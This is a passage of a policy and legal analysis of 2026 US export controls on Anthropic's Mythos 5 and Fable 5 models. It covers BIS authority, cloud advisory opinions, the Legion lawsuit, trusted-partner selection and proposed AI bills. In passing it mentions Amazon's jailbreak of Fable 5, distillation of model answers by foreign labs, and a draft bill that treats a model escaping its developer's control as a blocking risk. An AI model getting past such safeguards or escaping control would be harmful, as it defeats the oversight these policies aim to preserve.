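The rules for foreign applicants are less clear. Anthropic's current help page lists no requirement to be American. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards as proof of identity and includes CHECK, a British government scheme, in its list of useful accreditations, so it evidently expects some applicants from abroad. Foreign members of Glasswing should also have gained access to Mythos 5.1 in October, because Anthropic promised in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* to move existing members to the new programme without a fresh application and made no exception for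 those overseas.

On the same page, Anthropic listed reasons it might reject an organisation, including the laws where it operates, the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities, and the risk that the organisation could be compelled to hand over access. Anthropic named no countries, but the last risk would be a difficulty for a company in a state whose security services can demand its cooperation. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are Anthropic's own criteria, though Lutnick expressed the same concern about diversion in his letters.

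The US government remains directly involved in Specialized Access. Anthropic wrote in October that it was still working with US officials to increase the number of eligible organisations "both in the US and internationally". A new foreign applicant for this tier, such as a team testing a European power grid, therefore has to go through a review involving the US government, although the June 12 order no longer requires a licence.

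## Whether giving access to a model is an export

When Lutnick wrote on 26 June that certain users of Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, he assumed he had been entitled to require one. If he was wrong, most users at the organisations in Annex A never needed an exemption, and Anthropic could lawfully have served its foreign customers throughout June. No court has ruled on this.

The Commerce Department has not published its legal reasoning, but the authorities Lutnick cited suggest an argument with three premises:

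- Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are technology that export-control law covers.
- Anthropic exports or releases that technology when it lets a foreign person use a model over the internet.
- The risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the models justifies requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world.

The argument holds only if all three premises are true. The premise about access is the hardest to defend, because BIS had been telling cloud companies nearly the opposite since 2009.

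### The form of the order and the laws it cited

Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing broader restrictions. The letters take effect immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Alan Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that they let BIS avoid the delay of notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers public responses before adopting it.

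Mayer Brown describes the two authorities Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item under the regulations. BIS must first find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users, or be put to military-intelligence use, in countries of concern such as China and Russia.

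Each authority applies to cases the other doesn't. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item under the regulations but only for particular countries, while Section 4817(b)(1) has no list of countries but covers only certain technologies and may require a slower procedure. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick from four members of the House, says the department must consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies a technology as emerging.

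### Whether a model is controlled technology

Mayer Brown believes the department had never before applied export controls to a model as a whole, rather than to its weights or code. The statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of something else. A centrifuge blueprint, for example, qualifies because people need it to build the centrifuge. Lutnick did not identify anything that people need Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, long before systems like Mythos 5 existed.

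The government's best reply is that a model consists largely of its weights. Anyone who copied the weights of Mythos 5 and had enough computing power could run the model without Anthropic. Rozenshtein therefore considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls. The government is probably right about weights, but this argument applies only to people who can access them, such as some of Anthropic's researchers, and not to a bank's security engineer, who never handles them.

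The Trump administration was also inconsistent, because it was abandoning controls on models in its published rules while it imposed a much broader one on a single company by private letter. In January 2025 the Biden administration had added an entry for AI model weights to the list of controlled items, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally deleted the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Section 744.22(b) does not depend on that entry, since it applies to any item under the regulations.

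The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption for Fable 5. The government could answer that Anthropic only let people query Fable 5 and never distributed it, but that would weaken the government's premise that letting people use a model releases it. If giving one foreign customer access releases the technology, then giving the whole public access looks a lot like publishing it. The exemption would be harder to claim for Mythos 5, which went only to selected organisations.

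### What a user receives

Suppose a French engineer in New York asks Mythos 5 to check a payment system for flaws. Her question goes to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs, and she gets back a written answer. She never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

To restrict a foreign user inside the United States, the government has to show a deemed export, which requires a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the definition of a release in a 2016 rule that Harvard Law Review discusses. BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Similarly, a driver can use a car every day without learning how to build its engine. Harvard Law Review concludes that if using a model is not a release, the Commerce Department had no authority to restrict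 foreign users inside the country.

If the engineer moves to Frankfurt, the government can also argue that Anthropic is sending the model abroad, although the model stays on its server. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Officials could reply that capability is what matters, because an intelligence service that wants to break into a power company needs a working exploit and may not care who owns the machine that wrote it. That is a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but it does not show that the existing definition of an export covers access.

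Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export controls have long covered source code and electronic transfers, so a model being intangible does not prevent them from applying. The new step was to regulate a service that anyone can call at any time under rules about handing an identifiable item from one party to another.

### Distillation

The government has a stronger argument if a model's answers reveal something of the model itself. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have extracted capabilities from its models by training their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. The department could quote those warnings to argue that giving access to a model gradually releases its technology.

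Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can work backwards, slowly and with difficulty, from object code to something like the source, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same reasoning, it argues, a model's answers should not count as a release just because they could be used for distillation.

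The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because BIS explicitly excluded object code and has written nothing similar about a model's answers. Even if distillation counts as a release, it takes a massive number of questions. That might justify a limit on bulk use or a ban on laboratories suspected of copying, but it is a poor reason to require a licence before a single French engineer can ask about a payment system.

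### Rozenshtein's theory of outputs

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another route. The regulations may cover equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 writes instructions that someone needs to develop or use such a tool, the instructions could be controlled technology. This avoids the argument over release, since the user plainly receives the instructions. An American engineer who emailed the same instructions abroad might need a licence, and it would be odd if the engineer could avoid that rule by having a model write the email.

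The theory does not fit Lutnick's order. He restricted the models, not their outputs, and Harvard Law Review objects that he did not name any controlled items that the outputs would help develop. He also restricted access before the model had produced any answer, and access to an answer that does not yet exist is at most potential access. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations use "required" where the statute uses "necessary".

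The practical difference between the theories depends on who is using the model and for what:

| What the law would control | Anthropic researcher on a work visa who handles the weights | French engineer in New York using Mythos 5 | Canadian asking Fable 5 for a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Weights and dangerous answers | Licence | Licence for some answers, such as a working exploit | No licence |
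| Weights and any use of the model | Licence | Licence | Licence |

Only the broadest theory matches the June 12 order. Rozenshtein recognised this and wrote that a ban on all foreign access would need to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. For Fable 5, that justification depends on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, which is disputed. The government's case is easier to make for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had removed the cybersecurity block so that approved users could get working exploits.

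### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS had considered remote access three times before. In October 2008 a company asked it about renting out computing power over the internet. BIS (2009) replied the following January that the service was not subject to the regulations, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. In 2026 Anthropic shut down two models because it could not check its customers' nationality.

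In the second opinion, of January 2011, BIS confirmed that a cloud company does not export its customers' data by letting a foreign employee maintain the servers, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The employee might still need a licence to see other controlled software or technology. This opinion would not have protected an Anthropic researcher who works with the weights.

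The BIS opinion closest to Anthropic's business, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014), concerns customers who use an application on the provider's server without downloading it. BIS reasoned that no software leaves the country, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. On this reasoning, a German bank that sends its code to Mythos 5 and gets back a list of flaws has not received the model.

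The government can still distinguish all three. In 2009 the customers ran programs that the provider could not see, whereas Anthropic's own model writes the answers its customers receive. A reservation in the 2014 opinion also helps the government. BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though there was no export of software. It did not explain what it meant, but a server that returns instructions for a controlled tool would be an obvious example. BIS also warned in 2009 that its answer might not hold if the facts were different. Nixon Peabody (2011) similarly cautioned that the opinions then available covered only a limited range of scenarios.

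When the 2014 opinion appeared, Burns (2014) wrote in *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* that it was a "tricky metaphysical question" when software in the cloud is exported. A customer can get much the same benefit from a program whether it runs on a server in Virginia or a laptop in Munich, but under the BIS opinions only the download counts as an export.

The opinions are good evidence against treating access as an export of software, but weaker evidence against treating some answers as exports of technology. They support the second row of the table better than the third. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry had relied on the opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick's order took the opposite approach.

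The 2009 opinion also mentions a rule in the regulations that does cover services. At the time, an American provider needed a licence if it knew its service would directly help certain countries develop missiles, or help anyone develop chemical or biological weapons. But that rule depended on what the provider knew about a particular customer's work, so it offers little support for a restriction on every foreigner.

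### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access as well as exports, reexports and transfers. BIS could then license remote access and penalise violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The firm added that BIS did not then regard cloud computing services as exports.

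Critics of the June 12 order ask why Congress would need to grant BIS a power it already had. When the bill's Senate sponsors introduced their version, they acknowledged that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover remote use.

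The government could answer that legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief supporting the bill, says the bill would "clarify" BIS's authority. The bill's supporters were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) called this the "cloud loophole" and reported on 30 July that the bill was still moving through Congress. IAPS considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow even for the bill's own purpose. If the bill passed with that definition, lawyers might still argue over whether the law covered a hosted model such as Mythos 5.

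BIS then acted on the chip problem without waiting for the bill. Its November 2026 rule would "address remote access" to advanced chips and servers (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Because the requirement applies to shipping the chips, which is an export on any reading, BIS did not have to declare that renting them is also an export.

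That choice suggests that BIS still saw a legal difference between shipping an item and letting someone use it. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the bureau's earlier position on cloud services. But BIS may be moving towards a broader view. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also uses the rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier data-centre arrangements were legal.

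### From certain countries to every foreign person

Even if access is an export, the government has to justify a worldwide requirement. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. Lutnick's order also applied to users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Toronto, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would assist. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says that using this basis to cover every foreign person was unprecedented.

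The best defence of a rule that reaches beyond China is that diversion usually passes through other countries. A Chinese intelligence officer who wants Mythos 5 might use a front company in Singapore or a Canadian engineer's stolen login rather than apply from Beijing. A rule limited to China would miss both, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell its foreign users apart.

This defence works for a short emergency measure, but it sets no clear limit on what BIS could restrict. An intelligence officer could also steal an American's login, yet the order did not require a licence for Americans in the United States. Almost any valuable technology could be diverted through a friendly country, so BIS could use the same reasoning to extend a rule about a few countries to all of them whenever it chose. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June also weakens the defence. He let the foreign employees of listed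 organisations use Mythos 5, apparently whatever their nationality, which suggests that he considered the employer's controls a better safeguard than restrictions based on nationality.

The government could instead base the worldwide scope on section 4817(b)(1), which is not limited to military intelligence. That would solve the problem of which countries are covered, but the department would then face the procedural question that the four House members raised.

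Lutnick did not give up the theory when he withdrew the controls. Fox Business quotes him as basing the 30 June decision on BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. He was citing a change in the risks, and he conceded nothing about his power to act.

### Other powers the government might have used

Harvard Law Review considers whether the Treasury's sanctions powers would have worked better. Those powers rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers transactions as well as exports, and the Treasury already uses them to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But the act bars controls on "informational materials" to protect the free exchange of ideas, and a model's answers may count as such materials. The Treasury also has no equivalent to an "is informed" letter. A related executive order on foreign threats to American communications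 technology was designed for imports.

Mayer Brown proposes a more conventional route within export-control law. Once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, BIS could put models with those features in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Every developer could then check its models against a published threshold. This would have answered the complaint that the department had singled out Anthropic, but it would not have settled whether a customer's use of a model is an export.

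### The executive order's clause on licensing

The White House's published text of President Trump's 2 June executive order states in section 3(c) that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. An opinion piece in Transformer, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, complained that the administration had then "reached past that executive order" to use export controls.

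This is weak as a legal objection. The clause says only that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing. It does not forbid licensing under another law, and Lutnick relied on ECRA and its regulations. Trump also wrote in section 5 that the executive order does not affect agencies' existing legal powers and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. So Anthropic could not have used section 3(c) to defeat the June 12 order. For the same reason, Lutnick could not use the executive order to fill a gap in his export-control powers.

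The clause has more force as a statement of policy. Companies that read it in early June could reasonably have expected to release a model without permission. An export licence formally concerns only foreign users, but Anthropic could not separate them from Americans, so in practice it needed the licence to release the model at all. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, linked the voluntary framework to this power when Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the executive order. Companies may still call their participation voluntary, but refusing has become much riskier.

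### The Liccardo letter and Kessler's testimony

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu. They put twelve questions to him, several of which go to the premises of the legal argument. They asked for:

- every law and regulation on which the department relied
- the facts behind the finding of a military-intelligence risk
- the technical tests behind it, and who had carried them out
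- an explanation of whether other public models, including ones anyone can download, had the same abilities

They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. They asked for an answer by 26 June. Lutnick approved the trusted partners that day, but no reply to the four members appears to be public.

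At the July hearing before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler said the order had not needed an interagency review. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before it sends an "is informed" letter.

This answer may be enough for section 744.22(b), which provides for such letters. It is less clearly enough for section 4817, because the House members were asking about a separate step, identifying an emerging technology. In S&P Global's account, Kessler spoke about the letters in general and did not address that step. If the members read the statute correctly, the department could use the quick procedure only under section 744.22(b), and would then have to defend applying a rule about certain countries to the whole world.

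Representative Pramila Jayapal also questioned Kessler about the evidence for the order. She asked about the report that Amazon's Andy Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI-testing body, but did not describe any test results. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, so CAISI's assessment would be among the most useful documents for judging the order.

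Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company and Anthropic customer, brought the question to court by suing the government in federal court in Washington, The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and said it had a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled that it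 would also seek an injunction to block its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported.

Legion had employees in Canada, which probably strengthened its position. The government could have told a purely American customer that Anthropic, not the order, had cut it off. That would have been harder to say about the staff in Canada, because Anthropic was not allowed to serve them without a licence.

Legion's central claim was that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA. The lawsuit would therefore have tested whether access to a hosted model is a release of technology. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials. That argument was weaker against this order because the protection comes from IEEPA, while Lutnick had relied on export-control law, which has no identical limit.

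The 26 June approval did not help Legion because it covered only Mythos 5. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case ended before a judge decided whether the government had that power.

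## Whether the government should choose who gets access

Even if Congress had clearly given Lutnick the power he used in June, it would be debatable whether a Commerce Secretary should decide which organisations get a model like Mythos 5. Somebody had to choose, because Anthropic itself thought the model too dangerous to sell to everyone.

Some of the sharpest critics of the June arrangement accept that the government should have a role. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls a security review before release "reasonable in principle". Adam Conner, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same. Both object mainly to the secrecy and the lack of rules.

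### The case for a government list

A flaw in the software that runs a power grid can do far more damage than one in a photo app, so it makes sense for the people who defend power grids to get the model first. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that President Trump's June executive order gives trusted partners the purpose of defending such systems.

However, this is an argument for releasing the model in stages, which Anthropic had been doing since April. A government list is justified only if officials are better than the company at choosing who gets access.

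Government officials might be better placed than Anthropic to choose who gets access, because they can know things that the company does not. For example, an intelligence agency may have learned that a foreign service has recruited an engineer at an applicant company, while Anthropic mostly relies on what applicants tell it and on public information. The suspicion about SK Telecom may have been such a case, but officials never published their evidence.

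Officials also lose no sales when they refuse someone access. Anthropic earns money from its partners, and SK Telecom was also an investor. Reddie points out that AI companies may have technical expertise that governments lack, but their commercial incentives do not necessarily match public objectives.

The administration defended its handling of the matter as fast. When Semafor reported that the heads of AI companies were unhappy about losing time, the Commerce Department's spokesman replied that it had dealt with its concerns about Anthropic "in just two weeks". Congress would have taken much longer. But the department's own order had caused the interruption, and defenders at the approved organisations could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws during those two weeks. The department's speed is a good answer to the complaint that officials were slow, but it does not address the objection that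 they should have left the defenders' access alone.

### Secret criteria and the rule of law

John Coleman, legislative counsel at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies or "why everyone else is excluded". In the Reuters report carried by Hiru News, he said this gave the government too much power and raised questions about the rule of law. Under the rule of law, people can find out in advance what officials require of them, and officials apply the same requirements to everyone. A company left off Annex A could not find out what the requirements were or whether officials had applied them equally.

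The government could reply that openness would help attackers. Spies could use a list of organisations with Mythos 5 to choose whose login to steal, and a front company could learn from a detailed standard what to fake. This is a fair reason to withhold the names and some of the tests, but it does not justify keeping every criterion secret. De Mooy notes that the government has for decades published the encryption strength or computing performance that triggers an export control, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

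Officials could also act on secret information about one applicant and still tell the others what standard they apply. De Mooy recommends that officials give developers written reasons for restricting a model, redacted only where necessary for national security, and let them appeal to a different authority. The same protections would work for an organisation refused access.

The administration may not have had any settled criteria to publish. On the day of the letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval for a broad release. The post was about releasing models, not choosing partners, but the administration was improvising both at the same time.

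Conner describes two ways the administration could abuse the secrecy. Before an election, it could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee, without telling anybody. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that politics shaped Annex A. But outsiders could not tell whether the selection was fair or corrupt, because both the list and the criteria were secret.

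Coleman's objection is the most damaging to the June arrangement, and Lutnick could easily have met it by publishing a page of criteria without naming any partners.

### Wider release and competition with China

Kate Koren, the former Commerce Department official, thought the approval did not settle "how companies can widely release updated models". She told Reuters that the longer the United States went without a system for this, the more likely China was to catch up. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. For example, a bank in Jakarta has a reason to buy a Chinese model if it cannot count on keeping access to an American one.

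Part of this worry faded quickly. Fable 5 returned on 1 July and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, and a delay of two or three weeks is unlikely to decide a technological race. But Koren wanted a system, and both companies negotiated their releases instead. The next developer could learn from them to talk to officials early, but not what it would have to show them.

Concern about China can also support restrictions. Wide access would help China catch up if a Chinese intelligence service got into Mythos 5 or a Chinese laboratory trained a model on Mythos 5's answers. Koren's argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended hold on public models such as Fable 5 than against careful selection of users for a model without a cybersecurity block.

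### Volatility and allied defenders

In less than three weeks, the Commerce Department shut foreigners out of two models, exempted about 100 organisations and then dropped the controls. Chatham House objected that such unpredictability confuses markets, is bad for investors and does nothing for security. De Mooy writes that universities, health systems and banks had discovered that a government decision could cut them off from a critical supplier without warning, and that there was no defined process for restoring access.

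Lutnick could answer that he was right to change his mind as the risks changed, and that he loosened the controls both times he revised them. That would be more persuasive if he had explained what had changed. If customers knew which problem had caused the shutdown and which fix had ended it, they could judge how likely another shutdown was.

Chatham House also doubts that such restrictions work, arguing that they cannot fully stop a valuable technology from spreading and that intervening just before a release does not slow the development of the next model. But a restriction can be useful even if it only delays the spread. If attackers get a comparable model three months later than they otherwise would, defenders have three more months to install patches.

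The extra time is worth more if foreign defenders can use it too. Hospitals in Ohio and Bavaria may run the same operating system, and a flaw that only a German team would have noticed stays unpatched in both if that team can't use the model. Chatham House adds that keeping the model from foreign AI safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about what it can do. Officials had reason to check foreign partners more carefully, but not to exclude them all.

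### Three ways to choose, tested on a rural hospital

Criminals who attack hospitals may soon have a model as good as Mythos 5. A rural hospital with 25 beds, two IT staff and no link to Project Glasswing would want to have one first.

If **the company alone** chooses, the hospital can at least write to Anthropic, which can agree without anyone else's approval. In June it would probably have refused, because it was concentrating on much larger organisations and had little commercial reason to vet such a small customer.

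If **the government alone** chooses, as Lutnick formally did in June, the hospital has no application form, standard or deadline. It could ask its member of Congress for help, but that favours organisations with good connections. De Mooy calls the list "an industrial policy without accountability" and expects that smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it. In principle, officials could treat small hospitals better than a company would, though nobody has shown that they did. Officials do not need the hospitals' money, and Trump's order names rural hospitals among those to be protected.

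**Published criteria** let a hospital see whether it qualifies and what it lacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on function, so that a hospital could qualify because of the work it does, whatever its size. Anthropic's October application programme is already similar, but the company sets the criteria. A hospital could apply for its lowest tier without any connection to Glasswing.

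| Who chooses | Can the hospital apply? | Does it know what to show? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Informally | Only if the company tells it | The company favours large or profitable customers |
| Government alone, as in June | No known procedure | No | Officials favour the well connected, and nobody can check |
| Published criteria | Yes | Yes | More users, so more chances for access to leak |

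Published criteria are the fairest of the three, but they might not help this hospital much. Its two IT staff may not have time to run the model, and the hospital probably bought its patient-record software from a supplier, so it could find a flaw but not be able to fix it. The hospital may gain more from its supplier having Mythos, or from buying a security service that uses the model and sends back finished alerts. The criteria should therefore cover companies that protect small organisations as well as the organisations themselves.

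Leaks are also a danger, because the country has thousands of small hospitals and each new account is another login to steal. That is a reason to limit what the lowest tier can do, as Anthropic now does, and to let officials object to particular applicants. That way, officials can contribute what they know about threats without drawing up the whole list in private.

### Anthropic's case for a power set in statute

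In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not meet those principles. Anthropic had supported such a power before the order. Two days earlier, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) had reported on the company's policy framework, which called for it.

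By October the company was privately showing members of Congress a draft bill. Politico obtained it, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

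Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing. The department would then have to ask a judge to block the release, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026).

Under this bill, the government would probably have lost the argument over Fable 5. Amazon's jailbreak produced help that weaker models could also give, which falls far short of an imminent billion-dollar cyberattack. Officials might have had a better case on Mythos 5 if they had evidence that a hostile intelligence service was using it, but they would have had to show that evidence to a judge.

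Anthropic has therefore proposed a law whose requirements it would probably have met in June. Neely, an adviser on AI governance, observes that regulated companies tend to set standards that they can meet. The law would also let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator might still be lenient with a company that could hire someone else the next year. But the requirement to go to court would be a real improvement on a private letter, even though Anthropic proposed it.

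The bill's reported terms cover blocking a model but not choosing who can use it. If Congress passed the bill in that form, Anthropic could apparently keep deciding by itself who gets Mythos.

### What became of the August framework

The voluntary framework under Trump's executive order could have answered many of these objections, but the White House kept it secret after declaring it finished in early August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the framework's tests and thresholds were classified, though the framework itself was not. The White House also did not say when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

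On 4 August officials went through the framework with more than ten AI companies at a closed meeting. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) says that only the companies at the meeting would get the details. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle those details, so the framework may not have been finished. The White House had not put any one department in charge, and Lutnick shared the lead with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

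Officials also told the companies that they would not, for now, ask to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This leaves a large gap, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the government can no longer limit who uses it, as it can with a model that stays on Anthropic's servers. A developer could even avoid the review by giving its model away.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result as a soft compliance system. The programme is formally voluntary, but she thinks a company cannot in practice refuse if the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

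The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The public therefore cannot tell how many models the government has reviewed or whether it has delayed any. De Mooy had proposed annual figures on reviews and delays, along with a rule that a model may be released when the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it.

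### How later models reached the public

GPT-5.6 followed the June pattern most closely. OpenAI opened it to everyone thirteen days after giving it to a small group of approved partners. The administration had given a "green light" the day before the public release, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes. CNA's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) also says the launch followed reported government approval. Conner sees this as the moment when government approval of public releases became formal practice, although no published rule required it.

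There is no public evidence that the Commerce Department issued another list of named users like Annex A. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, organisations that wanted Mythos applied to the company, though the government still took part in reviewing the highest tier.

Officials kept more control over when models are released. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described approval before release as the administration's current approach in *The strongest AI bills yet*. This is the journalists' description of an informal practice, and neither Anthropic nor the government has published an approval for the November models.

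In October the White House launched a more permanent effort, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which is meant to carry out an accord with six leading AI developers. Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). By August, Google had proposed a similar organisation, an independent body with industry backing and federal supervision that would check voluntary safety audits.

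In early December the force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. A common deadline is fairer than a private letter to one company. But if the largest developers write the standards, a small competitor, like the rural hospital, may have to meet requirements that others set without it.

### What Congress might put in its place

By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, but Anthropic's draft would override some.

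| Bill | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block them |

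The MONITOR Act comes closest to writing the administration's practice into law. A company in Anthropic's position would have to settle its dispute with officials before launch, not three days afterwards. This would spare customers a sudden shutdown, but it could delay every new model, which was Koren's concern. Its effects would depend largely on whether the regulator had to publish its standards and decide by a deadline.

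Trahan's bill does more to address secret criteria, at least in its July version, which she has since revised. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a new under secretary would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including those for licensing the independent testers, and the public could comment on drafts.

The strictest proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it, even internally, which partly answers Chatham House's complaint that controls at release come too late to affect development. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

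Conner wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision. These protections would matter most under the SAFE AI Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

Hashim and colleagues describe the three bills as concerning whether a developer may release a model, and mention no rules in them for choosing who gets early or restricted access. Congress could therefore pass any of them, and the rural hospital could still have no published way to become a trusted partner.

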